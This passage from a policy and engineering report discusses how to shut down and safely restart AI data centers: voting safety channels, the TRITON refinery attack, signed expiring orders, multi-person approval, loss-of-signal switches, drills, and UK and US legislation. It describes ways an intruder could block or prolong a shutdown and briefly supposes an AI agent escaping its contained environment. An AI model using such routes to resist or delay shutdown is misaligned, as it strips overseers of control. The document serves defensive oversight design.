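If the outside record is missing, engineers can test a doubtful checkpoint by going back to an earlier one they trust and repeating the steps between them. At Meta's interval of 100 steps, this takes the whole cluster about 33 minutes. If the calculations are exactly repeatable, the results should match bit for bit, though faulty hardware can also cause a mismatch. A match proves little if the intruder changed the training data, because the repeated run would learn from the same bad text.

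Without a trustworthy record of its checkpoints, the owner may have to discard all work done since the intrusion began. If the intruder was inside for ten days, a facility with 100,000 GPUs would lose 24 million GPU-hours. An abrupt halt loses about 28,000 GPU-hours on average with checkpoints as frequent as Meta's. Keeping a trustworthy record could save far more work than making checkpoints more often.

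Monitoring should be working before any jobs start, with logs going to separate servers, where an intruder in the cluster can't edit them. Without monitoring, staff might not notice the intruder returning, and they would have no record of how the site behaved in its first clean hours. NIST also advises monitoring restored systems to confirm that the repair worked.

The last step is to review waiting jobs and tasks assigned to AI agents. A scheduler that saved its queue may automatically start a job an intruder submitted before the halt. Legitimate tasks can also do harm. An agent that made a payment but had no time to record it before the power failed may pay again. Staff can hold the whole queue, cancel jobs that nobody claims, and ask owners to check any task that spends money, deletes data or changes another system.

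### The risk of a second attack

A rushed recovery often weakens the defenses against a second attack. Engineers may open a firewall so that a supplier can connect, turn off a signature check that rejects an old file, or share one emergency password among 30 people. If an intruder obtains the shared password, nobody can tell from the logs whether a login was the intruder's or a staff member's. The mass reboots, firmware changes and unusual logins during a restart also look much like an attack, so they set off thousands of alarms, which people are tempted to silence.

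Attackers have exploited recoveries before. After CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024, criminals sent its customers malware disguised as a repair tool. In Joe Slowik's interpretation, the 2016 attack on Kyiv's grid may also have been meant to make operators reconnect equipment without working protection.

Some bypasses are necessary. Amazon's engineers had to stop automatic health checks from removing capacity during the October 2025 outage. NIST suggests considering how long a workaround will last when choosing it, and gives the examples of an emergency measure that staff must remove within hours and a temporary one that they remove within two weeks. In practice, each bypass needs a named owner and an expiry time, preferably enforced automatically.

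Staff can also wrongly believe that they have fixed a vulnerability. CISA reported in its *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* that several organizations thought they had installed the necessary updates but were still running versions that were too old. NIST warns that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on other machines. Both are good reasons to have someone outside the repair team check the work.

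### Who may declare the facility safe

NIST recommends using set criteria to decide when a recovery is over, but leaves each organization to choose who declares it over. No single party at an AI campus knows enough to do that alone. Electrical engineers can vouch for the power equipment, the cloud company for its servers and the developer for its model. The owner loses money every hour the campus is down, and the official who ordered the shutdown may not want to admit that it was a mistake, so either could be biased. It would make sense for each party to sign off on its own part and for an outside investigator to confirm that the intruder is gone.

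H.R. 9917 has no procedure for ending a shutdown order. The Secretary of Homeland Security could presumably withdraw one, but the bill doesn't specify when the Secretary must do so or what the company would have to prove. The required audit checks whether the company carried out the order, not whether the system is safe to restart.

The bill's appeals are also designed to challenge the original decision. A company that finishes its repairs on day 70 would have missed the deadlines for a petition (48 hours) and for court review (60 days). It could argue that the order was no longer proportionate to the danger, but the bill provides no procedure for making that argument. It is also unclear whether an order to shut down a system forbids restarting it after the company has confirmed the shutdown. With penalties of up to $20 million a day, few companies would risk restarting.

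The nearest precedent is the US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic, which ended after 18 days of negotiation. The Commerce Secretary both issued the order and decided when the company had done enough. H.R. 9917 could easily lead to the same official ordering a halt and deciding when it ends.

The British proposal, amendment NC12, is better on this point. Its text, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), at least requires regulations that make reopening a data center depend on incident reporting and repairs. But it doesn't say who must approve the reopening, by when, or on what evidence. The requirement also covers only data centers, so it may not apply when a minister shuts down one AI system and leaves the data center running.

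False triggers are another gap in the regulations. If an impostor sent the shutdown order, or a minister acted on bad information, the fault lies outside the data center and its operator can't prevent a recurrence. The regulations would need a quick way to cancel such an order without requiring the operator to make unnecessary repairs.

The government has since proposed its own changes to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that an amendment tabled on October 19, 2026, would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and that later regulations would set the details. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described what is apparently the same clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. Such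 a power could provide inspectors to inform a restart decision, but someone would still need the authority to make that decision.

PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, raised a related problem in written evidence to Parliament in January. The bill already lets ministers order equipment to be disabled in some national security cases, but nothing requires operators to have a working off switch or a fallback for essential services. An operator without a fallback has a reason to leave a compromised system running, and would also have a reason to restart it too early.

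PauseAI UK would require operators to keep essential functions going in a reduced form during and after a shutdown, test both the shutdown switch and this fallback regularly, and report the results. Its proposals on safe shutdown don't include a restart test or a rule for ending a shutdown order. The fallback would still give investigators more time if it let a hospital or water company manage without the AI system.

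The group also argues that recovery is harder for AI than it was after CrowdStrike's update, because an AI system's normal behavior may drift and leave no fixed state to restore. This is a fair concern about systems that keep learning or store memories between tasks. If a model's weights don't change in use, the owner can check that the restored copy is identical to the approved one. That check doesn't establish that the approved model was safe, and if the model's own behavior prompted the shutdown, restoring an identical copy would bring the problem back.

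## Designing a shutdown that is hard to misuse and safe to reverse

Refineries and chemical plants have automatic systems that stop a process when it becomes dangerous. Their designers have long had to limit both unneeded shutdowns and failures to shut down when needed, and they have simple formulas for the trade-off. The formulas work well for equipment that breaks at random, but they can badly overstate the protection against an attacker.

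### Voting between channels

A safety system typically has sensors that detect danger, a controller that decides whether to stop the process, and valves or breakers that stop it. Suppose a data center has one such chain, or channel, for cutting power to the servers. A fault that would keep the channel from working often stays hidden until someone tests it or an emergency occurs. Let *λ* be the rate of hidden faults and *T* the time between tests. The chance of a fault between two tests is about *λT*, and on average it arises halfway through, so the probability of failure on demand is:

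*PFD* = *λT*/2

With two-out-of-three voting, three channels watch for the same danger and the system stops the process when at least two of them call for it. It fails on demand only if two channels have hidden faults at once. Three different pairs can fail, and each adds (*λT*)²/3, as Lundteigen and Rausand show in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*:

*PFD* = (*λT*)²

False triggers have their own rate. Let *λ*ₛ be the rate at which one channel calls for a stop without reason, and *MTTR* the mean time to repair it. A single channel causes false triggers at the rate *λ*ₛ. With voting, any of the three channels can go wrong (3*λ*ₛ), but one of the other two must also go wrong (2*λ*ₛ) before the repair is finished:

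*false trigger rate* = 3*λ*ₛ × 2*λ*ₛ × *MTTR* = 6*λ*ₛ²·*MTTR*

These calculations assume that faults are rare and that the channels fail independently. But a flood, a software bug or a technician's repeated mistake can disable all three channels. Engineers therefore assume that a fraction *β* of faults affects every channel. This adds *βλT*/2 to the probability of failure on demand and *βλ*ₛ to the false trigger rate, and slightly reduces the other terms.

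This example follows Lundteigen and Rausand in using one hidden fault per million hours, a yearly test (8,760 hours) and a *β* of 10 percent. It also uses one false signal per channel every 50 years and a repair time of one day, which Groot (2025) suggests as a typical value in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*.

| Channels needed for a stop | Failure on demand, independent faults | False triggers, independent faults | Failure on demand, 10% shared | False triggers, 10% shared |
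|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1 in 228 | One in 50 years | 1 in 228 | One in 50 years |
| Either of two | 1 in 39,000 | One in 25 years | 1 in 2,200 | One in 25 years |
| Both of two | 1 in 114 | One in 456,000 years | 1 in 114 | One in 500 years |
| Two of three | 1 in 13,000 | One in 152,000 years | 1 in 2,000 | One in 500 years |

With two channels, a designer can make false stops less likely only by making failures to stop on demand more likely, and vice versa. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both risks, which is why it is popular where a false stop is expensive. But if the channels share some faults, those faults cause almost nine tenths of its failures to stop on demand. Making one of the three channels different from the others would therefore help much more than adding a fourth identical channel.

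False triggers are also a safety problem. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, notes that operators who no longer trust a safety system may bypass it, and that each unnecessary restart is another chance for human error. IEC 61511, an international standard for process plants, requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of false triggers, though Ye finds that engineers often neglect this. Britain's amendment NC12 would set no such limit for data centers, and adding one would be an easy improvement.

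The formulas don't cover deliberate attacks. Suppose an intruder has a 1 percent chance of breaking into any one controller. If breaking into one doesn't help with the others, the chance of controlling at least two of three is about 0.03 percent. If the controllers are identical and share a password, the chance is 1 percent, the same as for a single controller. Unlike a random fault, an intruder can also wait for a real emergency before disabling the controllers.

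### The TRITON attack

In 2017, attackers put malware now called TRITON on the safety controllers of the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) found that they had entered the company's office network by May through a poorly configured firewall. They then used stolen credentials to move toward the safety system. According to CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), the protocol for programming the controllers required no authentication, although owners could restrict which machines connected to them.

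US prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian defense ministry research institute and allege that the attackers meant to disable the safety system while making it look normal (U.S. Department of Justice, *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*). An explosion or leak could then have occurred with nothing to stop it.

The Trisis malware shut the Saudi refinery down twice. In early June it accidentally tripped one controller. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault and restarted the plant after a week. On August 4 it tripped six controllers, and the refinery was down for another ten days. Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the August shutdown, said the June investigation included no cybersecurity analysis and missed an opportunity to prevent the second shutdown (CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019)).

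The controllers were Triconex models, which use two-out-of-three voting. Their manufacturer, Schneider Electric, reports in *Why triple modular redundancy matters in safety systems* (2022) that one customer has run more than 70 of them, some for over 30 years, without a false trigger. This is a sales anecdote, but it is plausible for random faults. By comparison, 70 single-channel systems that each triggered falsely once in 50 years would together average more than one false trigger a year.

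Voting is much weaker against someone who can reprogram the controller, because all three processors run the same program. The redundancy still helped in August, when the processors compared their code, the check failed, and the controllers stopped the plant. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware. Without those bugs, the malware might have stayed hidden until the refinery needed its safety system.

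The attackers later broke into a file server to learn how the refinery had responded. Data center owners should therefore protect the switch and also their shutdown procedures and drill results.

### Separate wiring and networks

The FBI advises owners to put safety systems on isolated networks, lock the controllers in cabinets, and keep the workstations that program them disconnected from everything else. It also recommends one-way gateways, which let a safety system send data but not receive it. At a data center, this would mean giving the shutdown controller its own cables, separate from the office network, the building management system and the computing cluster.

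Keeping the shutdown controller on its own network prevents an intruder in the facility's other networks from triggering a shutdown or disabling the controller. This requires extra cabling, a site visit for each software update and monitoring of another network. A remote switch can't be completely isolated, because it has to receive the shutdown order from outside. The owner can limit the incoming link to a short stop message and allow changes to the controller's program only from a locked room on site.

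Someone also has to keep checking that the separation works. Gutmanis said that the Saudi refinery had a secure design, but that a badly configured boundary between the office and plant networks let the attackers through.

### Signed orders that expire

A site needs to know that an order is genuine, current and meant for that site. The sender can put four items in the message and sign them with a private key:

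*order* = (site, action, serial number, expiry time)

The shutdown controller checks the order's signature with the matching public key. It then checks that the order names its own site, that the serial number is new and that the expiry time hasn't passed. These checks stop an attacker from forging an order, using a copy at another site or replaying an order from an earlier drill. The expiry time also limits how long an attacker can hold back a genuine order before releasing it.

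Public-key signatures have an advantage over the shared-key authentication that some utilities use for DNP3, in which the substation holds the same secret as the control room. A thief who breaks into a data center's shutdown controller would find only a public key, which can't be used to sign commands.

The weak point of a shutdown order that expires is the controller's clock. An attacker who sets the clock forward makes the controller reject every genuine order as expired, while setting it back may make an unused old order valid again. The controller can compare several time sources and raise an alarm when they differ. The expiry time is also a compromise, since ten minutes is plenty over a working network but too short if someone has to drive the order to the site.

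The site should require a different key for restart orders than for shutdown orders. Otherwise, anyone who steals the shutdown key could also undo a legitimate shutdown.

### Approval by several people

A signature proves which key someone used, but not that the right person used it. Requiring *k* of *n* key holders to sign protects against one stolen key or one angry administrator. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of obtaining any one key, and each key holder has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable in an emergency:

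| Signatures required | Chance that an attacker can give an order | Chance that officials can't give one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% |

Requiring approval from two of two approvers is a poor choice, because one unreachable person can block a shutdown. Two of five or three of five is much better. The choice between them depends on whether the owner is more worried about misuse or delay.

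These figures again assume independence. If all five people keep their keys on the same model of phone, one flaw could expose every key. If they all work for the same minister, their signatures may amount to one decision. A second signature also doesn't help much when everyone relies on the same faulty report. At least one key holder should have a separate source of information, such as the facility's own engineers.

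### Confirmation at the site

A person at the facility can call back on a known number, check whether anything unusual is happening, and then turn a physical key. An attacker who has stolen the signing keys would still have to deceive that person. This takes several minutes, and longer at a site with few staff at night. The operator may also refuse, or an intruder may have cut the phone lines.

A shutdown procedure needs a rule for when nobody answers the call to confirm a request. If the facility shuts down by default, an attacker with forged credentials can force a shutdown by keeping the phone busy, but if it keeps running, a busy phone can block a real shutdown. A sensible compromise is to disconnect the facility from outside networks when nobody answers, and to cut the power only after confirmation. Services would still go down, but training jobs could continue and engineers could reconnect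 the site quickly after a false trigger.

Britain may adopt a weaker form of this check. Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, ministers who order equipment disabled on national security grounds must consult the company "so far as it is reasonably practicable". PauseAI UK argues that consultation is too slow for autonomous systems, since the explicit exemption covers national security but not urgency. However, "reasonably practicable" probably lets a minister act without consultation when there is no time for it. When there is time, a short call to the company could reveal mistakes, such as an order that names the wrong building.

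### Time to save, and a timer that can't wait forever

A graceful shutdown gives programs a few minutes to save their state before the power goes off. It preserves recent training work, reduces the risk of damaged files and lets staff copy some of the evidence in memory. It also helps the grid, because generators can follow a gradual drop in demand more easily than a sudden one. A 500 MW campus that winds down steadily over five minutes sheds 100 MW per minute.

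Delaying the power cut so that servers can save their work also lets whatever prompted the shutdown continue for those minutes. The owner can reduce the harm by disconnecting outside networks immediately and using the delay only for saving. An intruder could also prolong the delay by making the software repeatedly report that it isn't ready. A timer outside the servers' control should therefore cut the power after, say, five minutes, whether or not they have finished saving.

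The delay also gives the senders time to withdraw the order. They need a cancellation message ready in advance, which the Hawaii officials lacked after their false missile alert. The emergency power-off button in a data hall should have no delay, because someone may be receiving an electric shock.

### Small steps and limited reach

Most incidents don't require stopping a facility. Feldgoise and colleagues give the example of a malicious customer using a commercial model. The company could stop that customer by blocking a network address or restricting access to the model. If an AI agent has left its contained environment without the company noticing, the response may require several broader measures at once and more coordination.

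A good procedure would require more authority for each larger step. One engineer on duty could suspend an account, two could stop a model, and three of five key holders could cut a campus's power. This makes the most harmful mistakes harder to make. But each step adds another switch to maintain and test, and people may waste time on mild measures that aren't working. The procedure should set a deadline for checking whether each step has worked and, if it hasn't, moving to the next.

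A limit on how many sites one order can stop protects against mass shutdowns, whether from an attack or from a bad central command like CrowdStrike's update. Each order could name a single site, and the device that holds the signing key could be set to sign at most one order every ten minutes. An attacker who took over the central computer could then stop one campus, perhaps two, before staff noticed. The signing device has to enforce the limit, because an intruder could change one set in the central software.

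With this limit, stopping 300 sites would take 50 hours, which is far too slow if a dangerous system is running at all of them. The device could allow a faster rate when more key holders approve it. Even then, officials would need to spread out the disconnections to protect the grid.

### If the signal disappears

A shutdown switch can stop the facility either on command or when a regular "keep running" signal disappears. Industrial safety systems often use the second design. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes a two-out-of-three output circuit that switches off the equipment it controls when two of its three sets of outputs go off. A broken wire then counts as a vote to stop, as in a normally closed emergency power-off circuit.

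A controlled stop is usually the safest state for a refinery, but a data center that runs models for hospitals has no equally safe state, because stopping it can also hurt people.

An attacker can exploit a remote shutdown system by cutting its communication cable. If the facility is designed to stop when the signal disappears, the cut shuts it down, and the attacker needs no key or password. If the facility stops only on command, the cut prevents officials from shutting it down remotely. Regular test messages over the cable would reveal the cut.

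A network outage could also trigger a loss-of-signal switch by accident. One remedy is to wait before stopping. If the link fails *r* times a year, outages last *m* hours on average, and the facility tolerates *D* hours without a signal, a simple model gives:

*false stops per year* = *r* × e^(−*D*/*m*)

If a facility's network fails twice a year for an average of one hour, a switch that tolerates no outage would shut the facility down twice a year. Tolerating outages of up to four hours would reduce this to once in 27 years, and up to six hours to about once in 200. Real networks have more long outages than these estimates imply, as Facebook's failure of more than five hours in 2021 suggests. If hundreds of data centers relied on the same network, one long outage could shut them all down.

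The tolerance also gives time to someone who wants to prevent a shutdown, because cutting the link would keep the facility running for six more hours unless officials could reach it another way. Proposed chip licenses involve a similar tradeoff, with a tolerance of days.

A switch that shuts the facility down only on command, with two monitored links, seems the better choice for a service that people depend on. A switch that acts when its signal is lost is more reasonable at a training site, where a false stop mostly costs money. It should tolerate several hours without a signal and save the run's state before stopping. In either case, the facility should stay off until someone on site resets the switch. If it restarted automatically when the signal returned, an unreliable link could turn it on and off repeatedly, and hundreds of sites could start drawing power at the same time.

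### What a drill should measure

Testing finds hidden faults that would stop equipment from working when it is needed. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a part with two such faults per million hours would fail a yearly test about once in 56 years. But a plant with 25 of these parts should expect to find a fault about every two years. If breakers had half that fault rate, a campus with 500 of them would find about four faults a year.

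Frequent testing can improve reliability more than extra equipment does. In the earlier example, a single channel tested monthly would fail on demand about 1 time in 2,700, compared with 1 in 2,000 for three channels tested once a year. Testing helps only the parts it exercises, so a test message that stops short of the breaker doesn't show whether the breaker opens.

A drill for stopping a facility should record at least the following:

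- the time from the decision to each later stage, including receipt of the order, confirmation, network isolation and loss of power at the servers
- the share of servers that stopped, and anything that stopped by mistake
- whether the site rejected forged, expired and misaddressed orders
- whether the order got through with the main link disconnected and one key holder absent
- how long it took to cancel an order after sending it

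Staff should measure the restart separately, recording how long it took to restore power, cooling and storage and to begin useful work again. They should also record how many servers failed to start, the highest power demand, whether the newest checkpoint was readable, and which services couldn't start without one another. For a service with users, the drill should continue until the backlog has cleared.

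A few successful drills prove little about reliability. If a switch works *n* times in a row, its chance of failure could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that it fails less than 1 time in 100 would take about 300 successes in a row, or 300 years of annual drills. An owner with 20 data halls could run 300 drills in 15 months by testing each hall monthly. Equipment that the halls share would need separate tests, including an occasional shutdown of the whole site.

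Drills also carry risks. Staff may mistake a drill for a real order or, as in Hawaii, send a real message during an exercise. Using a separate key for drills reduces this risk but leaves the real key untested, so staff can occasionally test the real one on a single hall with no customers in it.

### What the law requires and what companies have tried

Amendment NC12 in the UK Parliament would make it an offense to skip the emergency exercises that its regulations would require. These exercises would cover only stopping a site, not restarting it, and the amendment leaves their frequency and any pass mark to the regulations.

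The amendment may never take effect. The Commons debated new clauses to the bill on June 16, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and has since given it a third reading. Members of the House of Lords were still asking for shutdown powers in September, which suggests the Commons had not added them. The government rejected the idea, arguing that blocking dangerous models in Britain would achieve little if they remained available elsewhere (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026)). That is a reasonable objection to relying on a national switch to stop a model that anyone can run abroad. It is weaker when the harm comes from a data center in Britain, and it doesn't justify leaving existing switches untested.

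Meta's region-wide power cuts provide the most useful published evidence from real drills, and they exposed a fault in the shutdown process. ERCOT's weekly hotline tests check part of the path a disconnection order would take, but not whether the breaker opens.

Meta was testing recovery from its own power failures, so its results are weak evidence of how quickly a company could verify and carry out a government order to stop an AI system. Companies may rehearse such orders privately. They have good reason not to publish every detail, but they could give a regulator the full results and publish basic figures, such as how long the stop and restart took and how many servers failed to restart.
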